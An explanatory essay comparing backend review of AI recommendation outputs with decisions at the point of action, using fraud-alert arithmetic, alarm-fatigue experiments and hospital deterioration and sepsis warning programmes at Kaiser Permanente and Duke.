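# Where to Place the Human in an AI Recommendation System: Review Before Delivery or a Decision at the Point of Action

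## Where can a human stand between an AI's output and the action?

An AI recommendation system takes the records of a case and produces a flag, a score or a suggestion about what to do. Hospitals use these systems to spot patients who are getting worse, and banks use them to spot stolen cards. Police forces and employment offices have used them to sort suspects and job seekers. In many of these systems a person stands somewhere between the output and its consequences, and the organisation that runs the system (the operator) chooses where.

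Two places matter most. The operator can employ someone to check each output before anyone else sees it, or the output can go straight to the person who will act on it or live with the result, and that person decides. The choice determines whose attention a false alarm takes up and how much the person deciding knows about the case beyond what the computer holds. The difference is easy to miss because the usual phrase, "a human in the loop", describes both arrangements.

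### One flag, from data to audit

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) trace a chain from source data through inference, recommendation, decision and action to feedback. They insist that a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution are four different things. The difference matters, for example, when hospital software flags a patient on a general ward as likely to deteriorate soon.

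The chain starts with data such as pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results. A nurse can correct a mistyped value or repeat a doubtful measurement, which improves every later step. A model then turns the data into a score, for example the estimated chance that the patient will need intensive care within twelve hours. Nobody on the ward can change how the model calculates the score. The company that developed the model can retrain or replace it. The hospital, unless it built the model itself, can complain or stop using it.

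The next place a human can stand is at the threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more patients in trouble but also produces more false alarms. Whoever moves it changes which future patients are flagged, without examining any of them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this kind of influence anticipatory, meaning that a person sets the limits beforehand, looks at how the system behaves and revises them.

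If the operator has backend review, it comes after the threshold. The reviewer can hold a flag back, pass it on, correct it or mark it as urgent. She receives no flag for a patient who scored even slightly below the threshold, so she can reduce false alarms but not missed cases, unless the operator also gives her a sample of unflagged cases.

At the delivery stage, people decide who receives the flag, through which channel, when and with how much explanation. A phone call to the doctor on duty and a coloured dot in the patient's record can carry the same information, but the dot is much easier to miss.

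At the decision step, the person who received the flag from the system or the reviewer can follow it, look for more evidence, set it aside or do something else. An override is a human decision that departs from the AI output. People sometimes have formal authority to override but little freedom to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

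A human can sometimes still intervene after someone has acted on the output. A doctor can stop an infusion or change a dose, but some actions are complete before anyone reviews them. The EDPS gives the example of a system that selects people for arrest and search. An officer may release a suspect after reviewing the case properly, but the suspect has already been arrested.

Two steps remain after the action: appeal and audit. In an appeal, the person affected asks the operator or a court to reconsider. This can reverse one outcome, but only if the person knows there was an automated output to challenge, and the EDPS warns that people do not always know. In an audit, somebody reviews many cases together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes what this involves in radiology. A radiologist who notices a wrong output can override it and change that patient's report.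 A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. Those later measures protect future patients but do not help the patient whose scan revealed the problem.

People can intervene in a single case or in future cases as a group. The EDPS regards the moment before an output takes effect as the most consequential. That is right for any one patient, but the threshold may matter more for the next thousand. Baum and Laux point out that elapsed time is a poor guide to which kind of intervention is taking place. A team that reviews a day's outputs overnight and releases them in the morning can still stop each one before it takes effect, but a weekly review of decisions already in force comes too late to do so.

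### The two placements

In **backend review**, a person working for the operator examines an AI output before it reaches anyone outside or triggers an action. For example, a nurse at a central desk reads each deterioration alert, opens the patient's record and decides whether to call the ward. The ward staff never hear about the alerts she sets aside. Nurses do this work at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system.

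In a **decision at the point of action**, the person who will carry out or undergo the action sees the AI output and chooses what to do. For example, a bank texts a cardholder to ask whether a payment is hers. She knows whether she made it, and her answer releases or blocks the payment. No analyst at the bank has to review the transaction first.

People in both positions can work for the same employer. If the same hospital employs the nurse at the desk and the doctor on the ward, "outside" in the first definition means outside the group that screens the output. The doctor decides at the point of action because she will treat the patient. A fraud analyst who reads a flag and blocks a card is harder to classify, since she both examines the output and triggers the consequence. She is closer to a backend reviewer because she works from much the same records as the model, and software carries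 out the block once she clicks.

An operator can also use both placements in sequence. The desk nurse screens the alerts, and the ward doctor then decides what to do about those that get through. The doctor makes no decision about an alert the nurse holds back.

### Reviewer, recipient, person affected

Discussions of "the human" in an AI system often confuse three roles. The reviewer checks outputs on the operator's behalf. The recipient sees the output and may act on it. The affected person bears the consequences of the action and may also be the recipient.

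With the bank's text, the person who decides is also the person who bears the consequences. The cardholder reads the message, and she is the one who is left at the till with a blocked card or who, if she approves a thief's payment by mistake, may have to fight to get the money back. At the hospital bedside, they are different people. A doctor receives the alert, looks at the patient and decides to wait. She is deciding fully at the point of action, with the patient in front of her and the means of treatment at hand. If she is wrong, she may face an inquiry, but the patient goes without treatment and may never learn that there was an alert.

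In policing and the courts, too, the person who receives an AI's output is different from the person it affects. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers received the ratings, which affected the suspects. When an organisation says that "a human makes the final decision", the human could be the reviewer, the officer or the suspect, and only the suspect risks losing her liberty. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) remark in *Humanwashing* that writers rarely describe the subjects of decisions as "in the loop".

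Gaube and colleagues stress that these are roles, and that one person can hold several. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool may also catch its mistakes and report a pattern of them. Baum and Laux give the example of an intensive-care clinician who works at several steps of the chain: she responds to alerts, overrides their order of priority and adjusts the alarm thresholds. They worry that after long use of the system, her own sense of which patients are in danger may come to follow its predictions, making her a weaker check on it than her position suggests. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure the effect, but it is a reason not to assume that someone at the bedside judges independently of the software.

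### In, on and over the loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. In early diagrams of remotely operated machines, sensors send information one way, commands travel back to the motors, and a person can sit inside the circuit. Wilson and colleagues object that a decision about a loan or a diagnosis has no such circuit, since information arrives from many places and the result does not routinely return to them. They also point out that in everyday use, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means telling her things, usually without expecting her to act.

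Official definitions differ. Singapore's data protection commission, the PDPC, set out three categories in its model framework of January 2020. With a human *in* the loop, nothing happens until a person acts, as when a doctor uses AI to list possible diagnoses and then makes her own. With a human *out of* the loop, the system acts and nobody can override it; the PDPC's example is an online shop that recommends products automatically. With a human *over* the loop, a person supervises and can take control, like a driver who chooses a route from a satnav and changes it on the way. The PDPC treats "over" and "on" as synonyms. DPEX Network's *'Human-in-the-Loop' Is Not a Magic Wand* separates them and uses "over" for governance of the whole system. The European Commission, presenting its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.

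In the Singaporean examples, the doctor, the shopper and the driver each receive an AI output and decide at the point of action what to do about it, yet they illustrate three different labels. The shopper even illustrates the absence of a human, although she decides whether to buy the shoes. The PDPC reasonably asked how much control the operator's staff or the user has over the system's execution, but its labels don't show where the person stands between the output and the action.

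Baum and Laux draw a cleaner distinction by asking what would happen if the person did nothing, because they say the spatial metaphor obscures the matter. If no output could take effect without her, as when she must press an approval button, she is a gate, and they reserve "in the loop" for this case. If the process would continue without her but she can stop or change it, as when she has ten minutes to veto an output, she is a switch, and they call this "on the loop". Gates and switches occur both in review before delivery and in decisions at the point of action.

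| | Gate: nothing happens without the person | Switch: it happens unless the person steps in |
|---|---|---|
| **Backend review** | The ward gets an alert only after the desk nurse releases it | The alert goes to the ward after ten minutes unless the nurse withdraws it |
| **Decision at the point of action** | The bank holds the payment until the cardholder confirms it | The payment goes through unless the cardholder answers "no" in time |

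The two designs differ most when the person is busy or asleep. A gate then blocks every output, including correct alerts, while a switch lets every output through. Neither design guarantees that the person uses judgment. Baum and Laux say that someone who must click "approve" on every case at a gate, and does so without judgment, is a necessary part of the process but provides no oversight.

### Four stages of automation

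*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes an older scheme for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying that decision out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The ward system gathers the readings and computes the score with little human help, suggests that somebody look at the patient, and leaves treatment to people. The bank's system automates the last stage too, by blocking the card as soon as the cardholder replies.

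The scheme corrects a habit of treating automation as a single scale, on which each higher level gives the machine more control and the human less. In a 2020 piece on the STS Roundtable site, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman complained that such a scale can represent only that trade-off. He also quoted Thomas Sheridan, who had helped devise the best-known version and was surprised at how seriously people took the published levels. The bank's text message is a small counterexample, because almost everything about it is automatic and the cardholder still has complete control over whether her payment goes through.

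The four stages don't help a designer choose between placements, though, because the desk nurse and the ward doctor both work at the third stage, selecting what to do. A designer can use the model to see how much of the selecting is left to people, but she still has to decide which people will do it.

### The vocabulary of error

Some flags will be wrong no matter who selects among them, and four measures describe how often. The **base rate** is the share of all cases that have the condition the system looks for. **Sensitivity** is the share of those cases that the system flags. The **false-positive rate** is the share of cases without the condition that the system flags. **Positive predictive value** is the share of flags that are correct.

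The false-positive rate and positive predictive value are easy to confuse. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients the system flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, so it determines how often the person reading them sees a false alarm. When the condition is rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the false-positive rate is low.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both beginners and experienced readers. Frequent agreement alone does not prove automation bias, because people should often agree with a tool that is often right.

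**Alert fatigue** occurs when people pay less attention to warnings or prompts as they accumulate. On a hospital ward, it tends to look like the reverse of automation bias, because staff dismiss correct alerts along with false ones. When people have to click "approve" before they can continue working, the same fatigue can lead them to approve everything.

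## How many false alarms can each placement bear?

A bank that suspects a stolen card can block it, or it can text the cardholder and let her decide. If the suspicion is wrong, the block leaves her unable to pay, while the text takes her a few seconds to answer. The bank can therefore send texts on much weaker evidence than it needs for blocking cards. How much weaker depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss.

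### The threshold rule

Suppose a payment has probability *p* of being fraudulent. If the bank acts and the payment was honest, the loss is L_false. If the bank does nothing and the payment was fraudulent, the loss is L_miss. The expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*) × L_false, and the expected loss from doing nothing is *p* × L_miss. Acting has the smaller expected loss when

*p* > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

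If a missed fraud and a false alarm cause equal losses, the bank should act on any payment that is more likely fraudulent than honest. If a missed fraud causes a larger loss, the bank should act at a lower probability of fraud.

Placement changes L_false. If a missed fraud causes a loss of 10 units and a wrongly blocked card a loss of 1, the bank should block a card when the probability of fraud exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If a text that the cardholder can dismiss causes a loss of only 0.05 units when it is wrong, the threshold for sending one is 0.05/10.05, or about 0.5%. The bank can therefore accept up to 10 false alarms for every true one when it blocks cards, and about 200 when it sends texts.

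The 0.5% threshold is too low, because it assumes that every cardholder reads the text and answers correctly. Suppose cardholders stop 70% of the frauds they are texted about and mistakenly report 2% of their own payments as fraud, which blocks their cards. On average, a text about a fraud then prevents 7 units of loss, and a text about an honest payment causes 0.05 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 units. The threshold rises to about 1%, or 100 false alarms for each true one. That is still about a ninth of the probability needed for a block.

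The rule applies to each payment separately. A batch of flags may be 30% correct on average and still include payments with only a 2% chance of fraud, and blocking those does more harm than good. An operator should therefore set its threshold by the weakest flag it would still act on. Its scores also need to match real frequencies, so that about nine in every hundred payments scored at 9% are fraudulent. And it has to count losses to other people, because a bank that ignores a customer's embarrassment at the till will set L_false too low and block too many cards.

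### 100,000 payments

To illustrate these thresholds, suppose 100,000 cardholders each make one payment and 100 of the payments are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. The bank's model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the frauds and misses 10, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest payments. Of the 1,089 flags, only about 8% are correct.

That is just under the 9% threshold for blocking. If the bank blocked every flagged card, it would prevent 900 units of fraud but cause 999 units of trouble for honest customers. The bank would do better to switch the system off or block only the highest-scoring cards.

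If an analyst reviews every flag before the bank blocks anything, and she passes 85% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, about 77 true and 50 false flags remain. The share of correct flags rises to 60%. But the bank now misses 23 frauds instead of 10, because she dismisses 13 that the model flagged. At ten minutes a case, the review takes about 180 hours, more than a month's work for one person.

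Alternatively, the bank texts all 1,089 cardholders. Cardholders act on 70% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, so they stop 63 frauds and reject 20 genuine payments. The other 37 frauds go through, and the texts needlessly alarm 999 people.

| Arrangement | Frauds stopped | Frauds missed | Cards wrongly blocked | False texts | Total loss in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
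| Block every flagged card | 90 | 10 | 999 | 0 | about 1,100 |
| Analyst reviews, bank blocks what she passes | 77 | 23 | 50 | 0 | about 280 |
| Cardholders decide by text | 63 | 37 | 20 | 999 | about 440 |
| Analyst reviews, then cardholders decide | 54 | 46 | 1 | 50 | about 465 |

The losses don't include the analyst's pay. Her review takes 180 hours and reduces losses by 160 units compared with the texts, so it is worthwhile only if her hourly pay is less than about nine tenths of the loss from one wrongly blocked card. The texts would keep losses as low as her review does if cardholders acted on nearly nine in ten true flags instead of seven in ten.

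Using both placements in sequence does worse than using either alone, because each step loses some of the true cases. The model catches 90%, the analyst passes 85% of those and the cardholders act on 70% of the rest, leaving 54%. This assumes that cardholders respond to texts equally whether 8% or 60% of them are correct. If screening raised their response to true flags from 70% to just under 75%, the combination would match the texts alone, not counting what the bank pays for the 180 hours. The case for screening flags before they reach a recipient therefore depends heavily on whether people respond better when flags are fewer and more accurate.

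The results also depend on the base rate. If fraud were ten times as common, the same model would produce 900 true flags and 990 false ones, so 48% of its flags would be correct, and blocking every flagged card would save more than it cost. If fraud were ten times rarer, the model would produce 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, and even the texts would cost slightly more than the fraud losses they prevented.

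Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that engineers had built sensitive detectors with low false-positive rates, but only a small proportion of the alarms would be true because dangerous situations are so rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of impending collisions and sounds in 0.5% of harmless situations. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, about one alarm in six is correct. The proportion falls to about one in 50 if one situation in 10,000 is dangerous.

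### When the reviewer has only the model's data

The analyst in the example passes only 5% of false flags. She might manage this if she could phone the shop or look up a travel booking that the model did not have. If she reads only the data that the model used, she is likely to repeat some of its mistakes. For example, if an honest customer buys three expensive phones abroad at midnight, the model would flag the purchases as theft, and the same records would look like theft to her.

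Suppose the false flags fall into two groups. In the first, the records look just like fraud, so she passes 85% of them, the same rate as for true flags. In the second, she notices something the model missed and passes only 5%. If the first group makes up a share *c* of the false flags, she passes a fraction 0.05 + 0.80 × *c* of all false flags. She still passes 77 true flags, whatever the value of *c*.

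| Share of false flags where her error coincides with the model's | False flags passed | Share of passed flags that are correct | Total loss in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 60% | about 280 |
| A quarter | 250 | 24% | about 480 |
| Half | 450 | 15% | about 680 |
| All | 850 | 8% | about 1,080 |

Once the analyst's errors coincide with the model's on about a fifth of the false flags, her review does no better than the texts, which need no analyst. If they coincide on all of the false flags, she discards the same share of true and false flags, so the ones she passes are no more accurate than the ones she received. She also dismisses 13 real frauds and spends 180 hours on the review. An analyst who agreed with the model about everything would dismiss no frauds, but only because she would pass all 1,089 flags.

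A reviewer's accuracy on her own is therefore a poor guide to what she adds. An operator needs to know how often she is right when the model is wrong, and can find out by giving her a sample of past flags with known outcomes. New information may improve her results more than extra time with the same records would.

### Setting the threshold for two

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analyses this problem in cockpits, automated factories and power plant control rooms. In its model, an automatic alarm and a person receive separate but partly correlated noisy signals about the state of the process. The alarm sounds when its signal passes a threshold, and the person then looks at the data and confirms or rejects the alarm.

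Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm the best balance of detections and false alarms on its own. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold was not the best one for the alarm and the person together. Joint performance depended strongly on how the person monitored the process, and Sorkin and Woods argued that designers could gain a great deal by considering that person's workload when setting the alarm. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) conclude from the same analysis that the pair may outperform an unaided human only when the alarm's false-positive rate is fairly low.

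An analyst who can check flags thoroughly makes a low threshold more attractive, since she will remove many of the false alarms it produces, but she needs enough time to check them. If the bank in the fraud example can pay for only 90 hours of review, she gets through about half of the 1,089 flags. Assuming she takes them in random order and the bank drops the rest, she confirms about 38 frauds. If the bank raises the threshold so that sensitivity falls to 80% and the false-positive rate to 0.4%, the model produces 80 true flags and 400 false ones. She can check all of these in 80 hours, and she confirms 68 frauds. The bank therefore stops about 30 more frauds, even though the model flags fewer of them. Any operator with a fixed number of reviewers, such as Kaiser Permanente with its desk nurses, faces a similar choice.

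Designers have often preferred low thresholds. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms in safety-related workplaces to a "fail-safe approach", in which designers try above all to avoid missing a critical event. This approach makes sense if false alarms only take time to dismiss, but less so if they also make people slower to respond to the next true alarm.

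### What a false alarm does to the next response

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of trust in a warning system. Compliance means taking the appropriate action when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no action while it is silent. In Meyer's account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance, although some later experiments have found that false alarms reduce both.

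When the condition is rare, people experience far more false alarms than misses. Without review, about one in 10,000 unflagged payments in the example is fraudulent. The analyst's mistakes raise this to about one in 4,000, which few people would notice, while the 999 false flags are much easier to notice.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how false alarms affect compliance in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They had 138 undergraduates work on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, which is known as probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to nearly all the alarms or almost none.

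Probability matching is a bad strategy if the person knows only that the alarm has sounded. Suppose 30% of alarms are true and the two kinds of error are equally bad. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 30% of them is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, then under the threshold rule the person should respond to every alarm, since 30% is well above 9%. Responding to a random share of alarms is never better than both responding to all of them and ignoring all of them.

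Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of reliabilities in four experiments with 256 participants. Students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of finished product. They could send a container for rework or let it pass. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. The researchers varied it by changing only the base rate of faulty containers, keeping the alarm's sensitivity at 80% and its false-positive rate at 40%.

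In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second block of trials, they responded to about 16% of alarms in the group where 10% were true, and to almost all alarms in the groups where 70% or 90% were true. Across all groups, 35 of the 56 students adopted a strategy of responding to nearly all alarms or nearly none, even though the averages at the lower reliabilities resembled probability matching, or responding to alarms about as often as they are true. In the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true (also 35 students), 16 students ignored at least nine alarms in ten, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

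The 16 who ignored almost every alarm showed the "cry wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms lead people to disregard true ones. This was sensible in the experiment, where they lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm. In a real plant, where a miss might be far more serious, it could be disastrous. Manzey and colleagues conclude that when nobody can check an alarm, letting the operator decide has little value. If most alarms are true, a machine can respond to them automatically. If most are false but a miss would be very serious, they recommend requiring operators to respond every time, as pilots are generally required to do with their collision-avoidance system.

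People also respond to warnings that carry no information. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students inspected simulated products with a warning light. They adjusted partly to how informative the light was, but kept responding to an uninformative one throughout the experiment. It was especially hard to ignore when it was part of the display they were judging. A reviewer who sees the model's score beside the evidence may have the same difficulty.

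### When people can check the alarm

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check the underlying data before responding. A check always gave the right answer but took about eight seconds, during which the students could not do their sums. Ignoring alarms nearly disappeared. Even when nine out of ten alarms were false, students checked most alarms, and nobody in the two groups with the least reliable alarms ignored 90% or more of them.

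As a result, the students with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions about them. Students were right about 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, and about 87% when 90% were true, because they often complied with the more reliable alarm without looking. But checking alarms meant completing fewer supply orders, an average of about 61 in the three groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

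The third experiment lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, and participants checked only slightly less often. Three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. The fourth experiment returned to the shorter check but gave another 60 students a second task at the same time. When 10% of alarms were true, students now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response. Being busy with other work seems to have mattered more than the effort of checking.

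These were short sessions with students, and alarms were frequent. In the group where 10% of alarms were true, the figures imply an alarm for about 42 of every 100 containers, or between two and three a minute. A fraud analyst's day is somewhat similar. At ten minutes a flag, she reads 48 in eight hours, and about 44 are false. Under the same model, a cardholder who makes one payment a day gets a false text about once every 100 days. The total number of false alarms is the same in both placements, but backend review concentrates them on a few employees, while texts spread them over 100,000 people. Nurses and doctors also receive alerts at the point of action, but one ward's alerts may all reach the same few of them, so this placement does not always spread the burden.

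Evidence from air traffic control also counts against a simple "cry wolf" effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 real-world alerts that two aircraft might come too close, and judged 47% of the alerts false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss or delay responses to true ones more often, and their aircraft did not come too close more often. Controllers had often begun to act before the alert sounded, which suggests they were watching the traffic themselves and using the alert as a backup.

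That result is less surprising beside the experiments, because controllers can check an alert against the radar picture and slightly more than half of these alerts were true. Other systems have performed far worse. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en-route centres were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, of which experts classified 313 as false. Finding no "cry wolf" effect when about half the alerts are true is weak evidence about what happens when fewer than one in a hundred are.

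Studies of drivers are mixed as well. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were reliable. The paper cites simulator studies in which more false alarms reduced compliance, and others in which drivers complied about equally at different false-alarm rates.

The share of flags that must be correct for people to keep responding varies with the conditions. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, people responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true and much more slowly at 25%. But students in Manzey and colleagues' own research kept checking alarms that were true only 10% of the time, provided they could see the evidence and were not too busy. For an operator choosing a placement, the time and information people have for each flag matter at least as much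 as the share of flags that are false.

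## What do hospital warning systems show about screening alerts first?

Hospitals have tried both placements in systems that spot patients who are about to become much sicker. Nearly every study compares a warning system with no warning system, rather than one placement with the other, so the comparison between placements is imperfect.

### Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor

In November 2013, Kaiser Permanente began testing the Advance Alert Monitor at two of its 21 hospitals in Northern California. The system estimates a patient's risk of deterioration, meaning an unplanned move to intensive care or a death on the ward, from laboratory results, vital signs, existing illnesses and similar data. The developers had fitted its formula to 649,418 hospital stays from 2010 to 2013, including 19,153 in which the patient deteriorated. Clinicians at the two hospitals could see the risk scores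 on their own screens, updated every six hours.

The pilot went well enough for Kaiser's leaders to extend the programme to the other 19 hospitals. When they did, they took the scores off frontline clinicians' screens and had a remote nurse review alerts before contacting the hospital (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*). The purpose was to minimise alert fatigue, according to Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*.

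The model now scores each patient every hour. When a score crosses the threshold, a remote nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse, whose job is to go to patients in trouble. The two nurses review the case together. The rapid-response nurse then assesses the patient and calls the physician, who can start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurse keeps watching the chart afterwards to make sure the hospital follows the protocol. Kaiser therefore uses both review before delivery and a decision at the point of action, in that order.

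The model issues an alert when a patient's risk of deterioration within 12 hours reaches 8%. By the threshold rule, this cut-off makes sense if missing a patient is at least 11 or 12 times as bad as a needless alert. At this setting, the model has a sensitivity of 49% and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Paulson and colleagues put the total at about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital per day. Ward staff still have to notice the half of deteriorating patients whom the model misses.

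Escobar and colleagues evaluated the programme at the 19 later hospitals between August 2015 and February 2019. Patients reached the alert threshold in 43,949 of 548,838 hospital stays. In 15,487 stays, the programme was running and the alert led to a response. In the other 28,462, the hospital had not yet adopted the programme, so the researchers worked out afterwards when an alert would have sounded. Within 30 days of the real or hypothetical alert, 15.8% of patients died with the programme running and 20.4% without it.

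After adjusting for differences between the patients and for trends over time, the researchers found a relative risk of death of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), or about a sixth fewer deaths. They estimated an absolute difference of 3.8 percentage points, or one death avoided for every 26 stays that reached the threshold. Patients in the first group also went to intensive care less often and left hospital sooner.

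### What the Kaiser result can't separate

Kaiser introduced the programme one hospital at a time and mostly did not randomise the order. The three hospitals where the researchers expected the most deaths and other outcomes went first, in random order. The order of the other 16 depended on practical and geographic considerations. About 60% of the stays with the programme running were at four early hospitals, so the result depends heavily on how those four changed. The comparison group also included every hospital's patients from the year before the first launch, when other aspects of care may have differed.

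Escobar and colleagues could not rule out that a broad change in hospital culture had saved the lives. Mortality hardly changed among patients who never reached the alert threshold (relative risk 0.97, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.02), which is partial evidence against this explanation because a general improvement in care might have helped them too. But intensive care admissions fell by about 6% in this group, so something may have changed for patients without alerts too. The researchers also compared how often staff measured vital signs and what treatments they gave, and found no differences large enough to explain the benefit.

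Even if the programme caused the whole reduction in deaths, the remote nurses may not have been the reason. They arrived at the same time as new protocols, training, oversight committees and wider access to palliative care. Kaiser also dedicated 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses to each hospital, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a description by AHRQ, the American federal agency for healthcare quality. That is exactly enough to keep one nurse on duty at all times if each works 40 hours a week. These nurses had no regular patients, and AHRQ reports that they documented an assessment and a response within three hours of the alert more than 90% of the time.

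Clinicians at the two pilot hospitals saw the scores directly, but the protocol there also differed in other ways, such as the six-hour updates, so Escobar and colleagues left these hospitals out of the main analysis. Adding them in a separate check gave similar results. That check pooled the two placements and compared having the programme with not having it, so it doesn't show which placement works better.

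It is also unclear how much screening the remote nurses do. AHRQ says the nurse reads the chart to decide whether to contact the hospital at all, while Escobar and colleagues say she reads the chart and then calls the hospital. If she forwards nearly every alert, she does little to reduce false alarms and instead helps by preparing the case and following up on the hospital's response.

### Sepsis Watch and the work of relaying an alert

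Duke University Hospital in North Carolina chose a similar arrangement after its earlier alerts to frontline staff about deteriorating patients caused significant alarm fatigue without improving outcomes, according to Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Armando Bedoya, a Duke physician, and colleagues had evaluated an automated version of the National Early Warning Score, a points system for vital signs. Deaths and intensive care admissions did not change, and frontline nurses largely ignored the score, according to a summary of that work by Escobar and colleagues.

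In November 2018, Duke launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department to help detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection for which early treatment is very important. Every hour, a deep learning model estimates whether each patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours, and a separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already do. A rapid-response nurse elsewhere in the hospital sees the results on a tablet as coloured cards. For a black card (criteria met) or a red one (high risk), the nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the senior emergency physician. The patient goes on the treatment list only if the physician agrees.

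On an average day, the department had around 200 visits, about 14 patients met the criteria, and another seven were at high risk. Before launch, the team ran the software silently for three months and set the thresholds based on both accuracy and the nurse's workload. They decided that one nurse should handle at most four high-risk alerts an hour. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. Sendak and colleagues planned to compare treatment before and after the launch, but their account covers only the system's design and introduction and gives no patient outcomes.

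Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight rapid-response nurses a few months later. Physicians said they tended to ignore pop-up alerts in the electronic record, and that a call from a person got their attention at once and caused less alarm fatigue. This is some of the most direct evidence for a human intermediary, but it comes from a small group of 15, four of whom had helped develop the system.

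The same physicians complained that every call interrupted them, often to tell them something they already knew. One said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he got a call an hour later because the model gave weight to the order. He had ordered the test because he was already thinking about infection. The nurse could see the order in the chart, but the original workflow required her to call anyway. After the interviews, Duke dropped that requirement for patients whose physicians had already ruled out sepsis or started treating it.

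Relaying an alert also took time. Some nurses didn't feel confident calling about a patient with a nearly empty chart, so they waited for more results, even though the model predicted well in the first hour after arrival. If the physician was resuscitating someone, the nurse might wait another hour or two to reach them. When a physician disagreed, the nurse usually deferred. One nurse explained that the physicians knew the patient and she was "looking at a computer screen".

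In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins found that Sepsis Watch had disrupted relationships between staff and that nurses did most of the work of mending them, which they call repair work. A nurse now had to phone a senior doctor she might never have met and suggest a diagnosis without seeming to challenge his authority, often without being able to say why the model had flagged the patient. Elish and Watkins describe this as emotional labour that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue.

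The interviews by Sandhu and colleagues show that nurses grouped several patients into one call and avoided phoning just before a shift change. They opened by asking how the doctor was, then mentioned a detail from the chart to show they had read it. Some doctors worried at first that ignoring a call could expose them to a malpractice suit. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, on being asked why the system had flagged a patient: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

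An operator that budgets only for the time a nurse spends reading charts will therefore underestimate the cost of having a nurse screen alerts first. Duke also found that treatment reminders worked better without an extra intermediary. The rapid-response nurse at first asked a charge nurse, who managed patient intake, to pass the reminders on. Duke changed the procedure so that she phoned the patient's own nurse instead.

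### Alerts that go straight to clinicians

Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, also sells a model that predicts sepsis. An external validation in 2021 found the model much less accurate than Epic had reported. The validation tested the model's predictions and provides little evidence about where to place the human, because a reviewer would have received the same poor flags.

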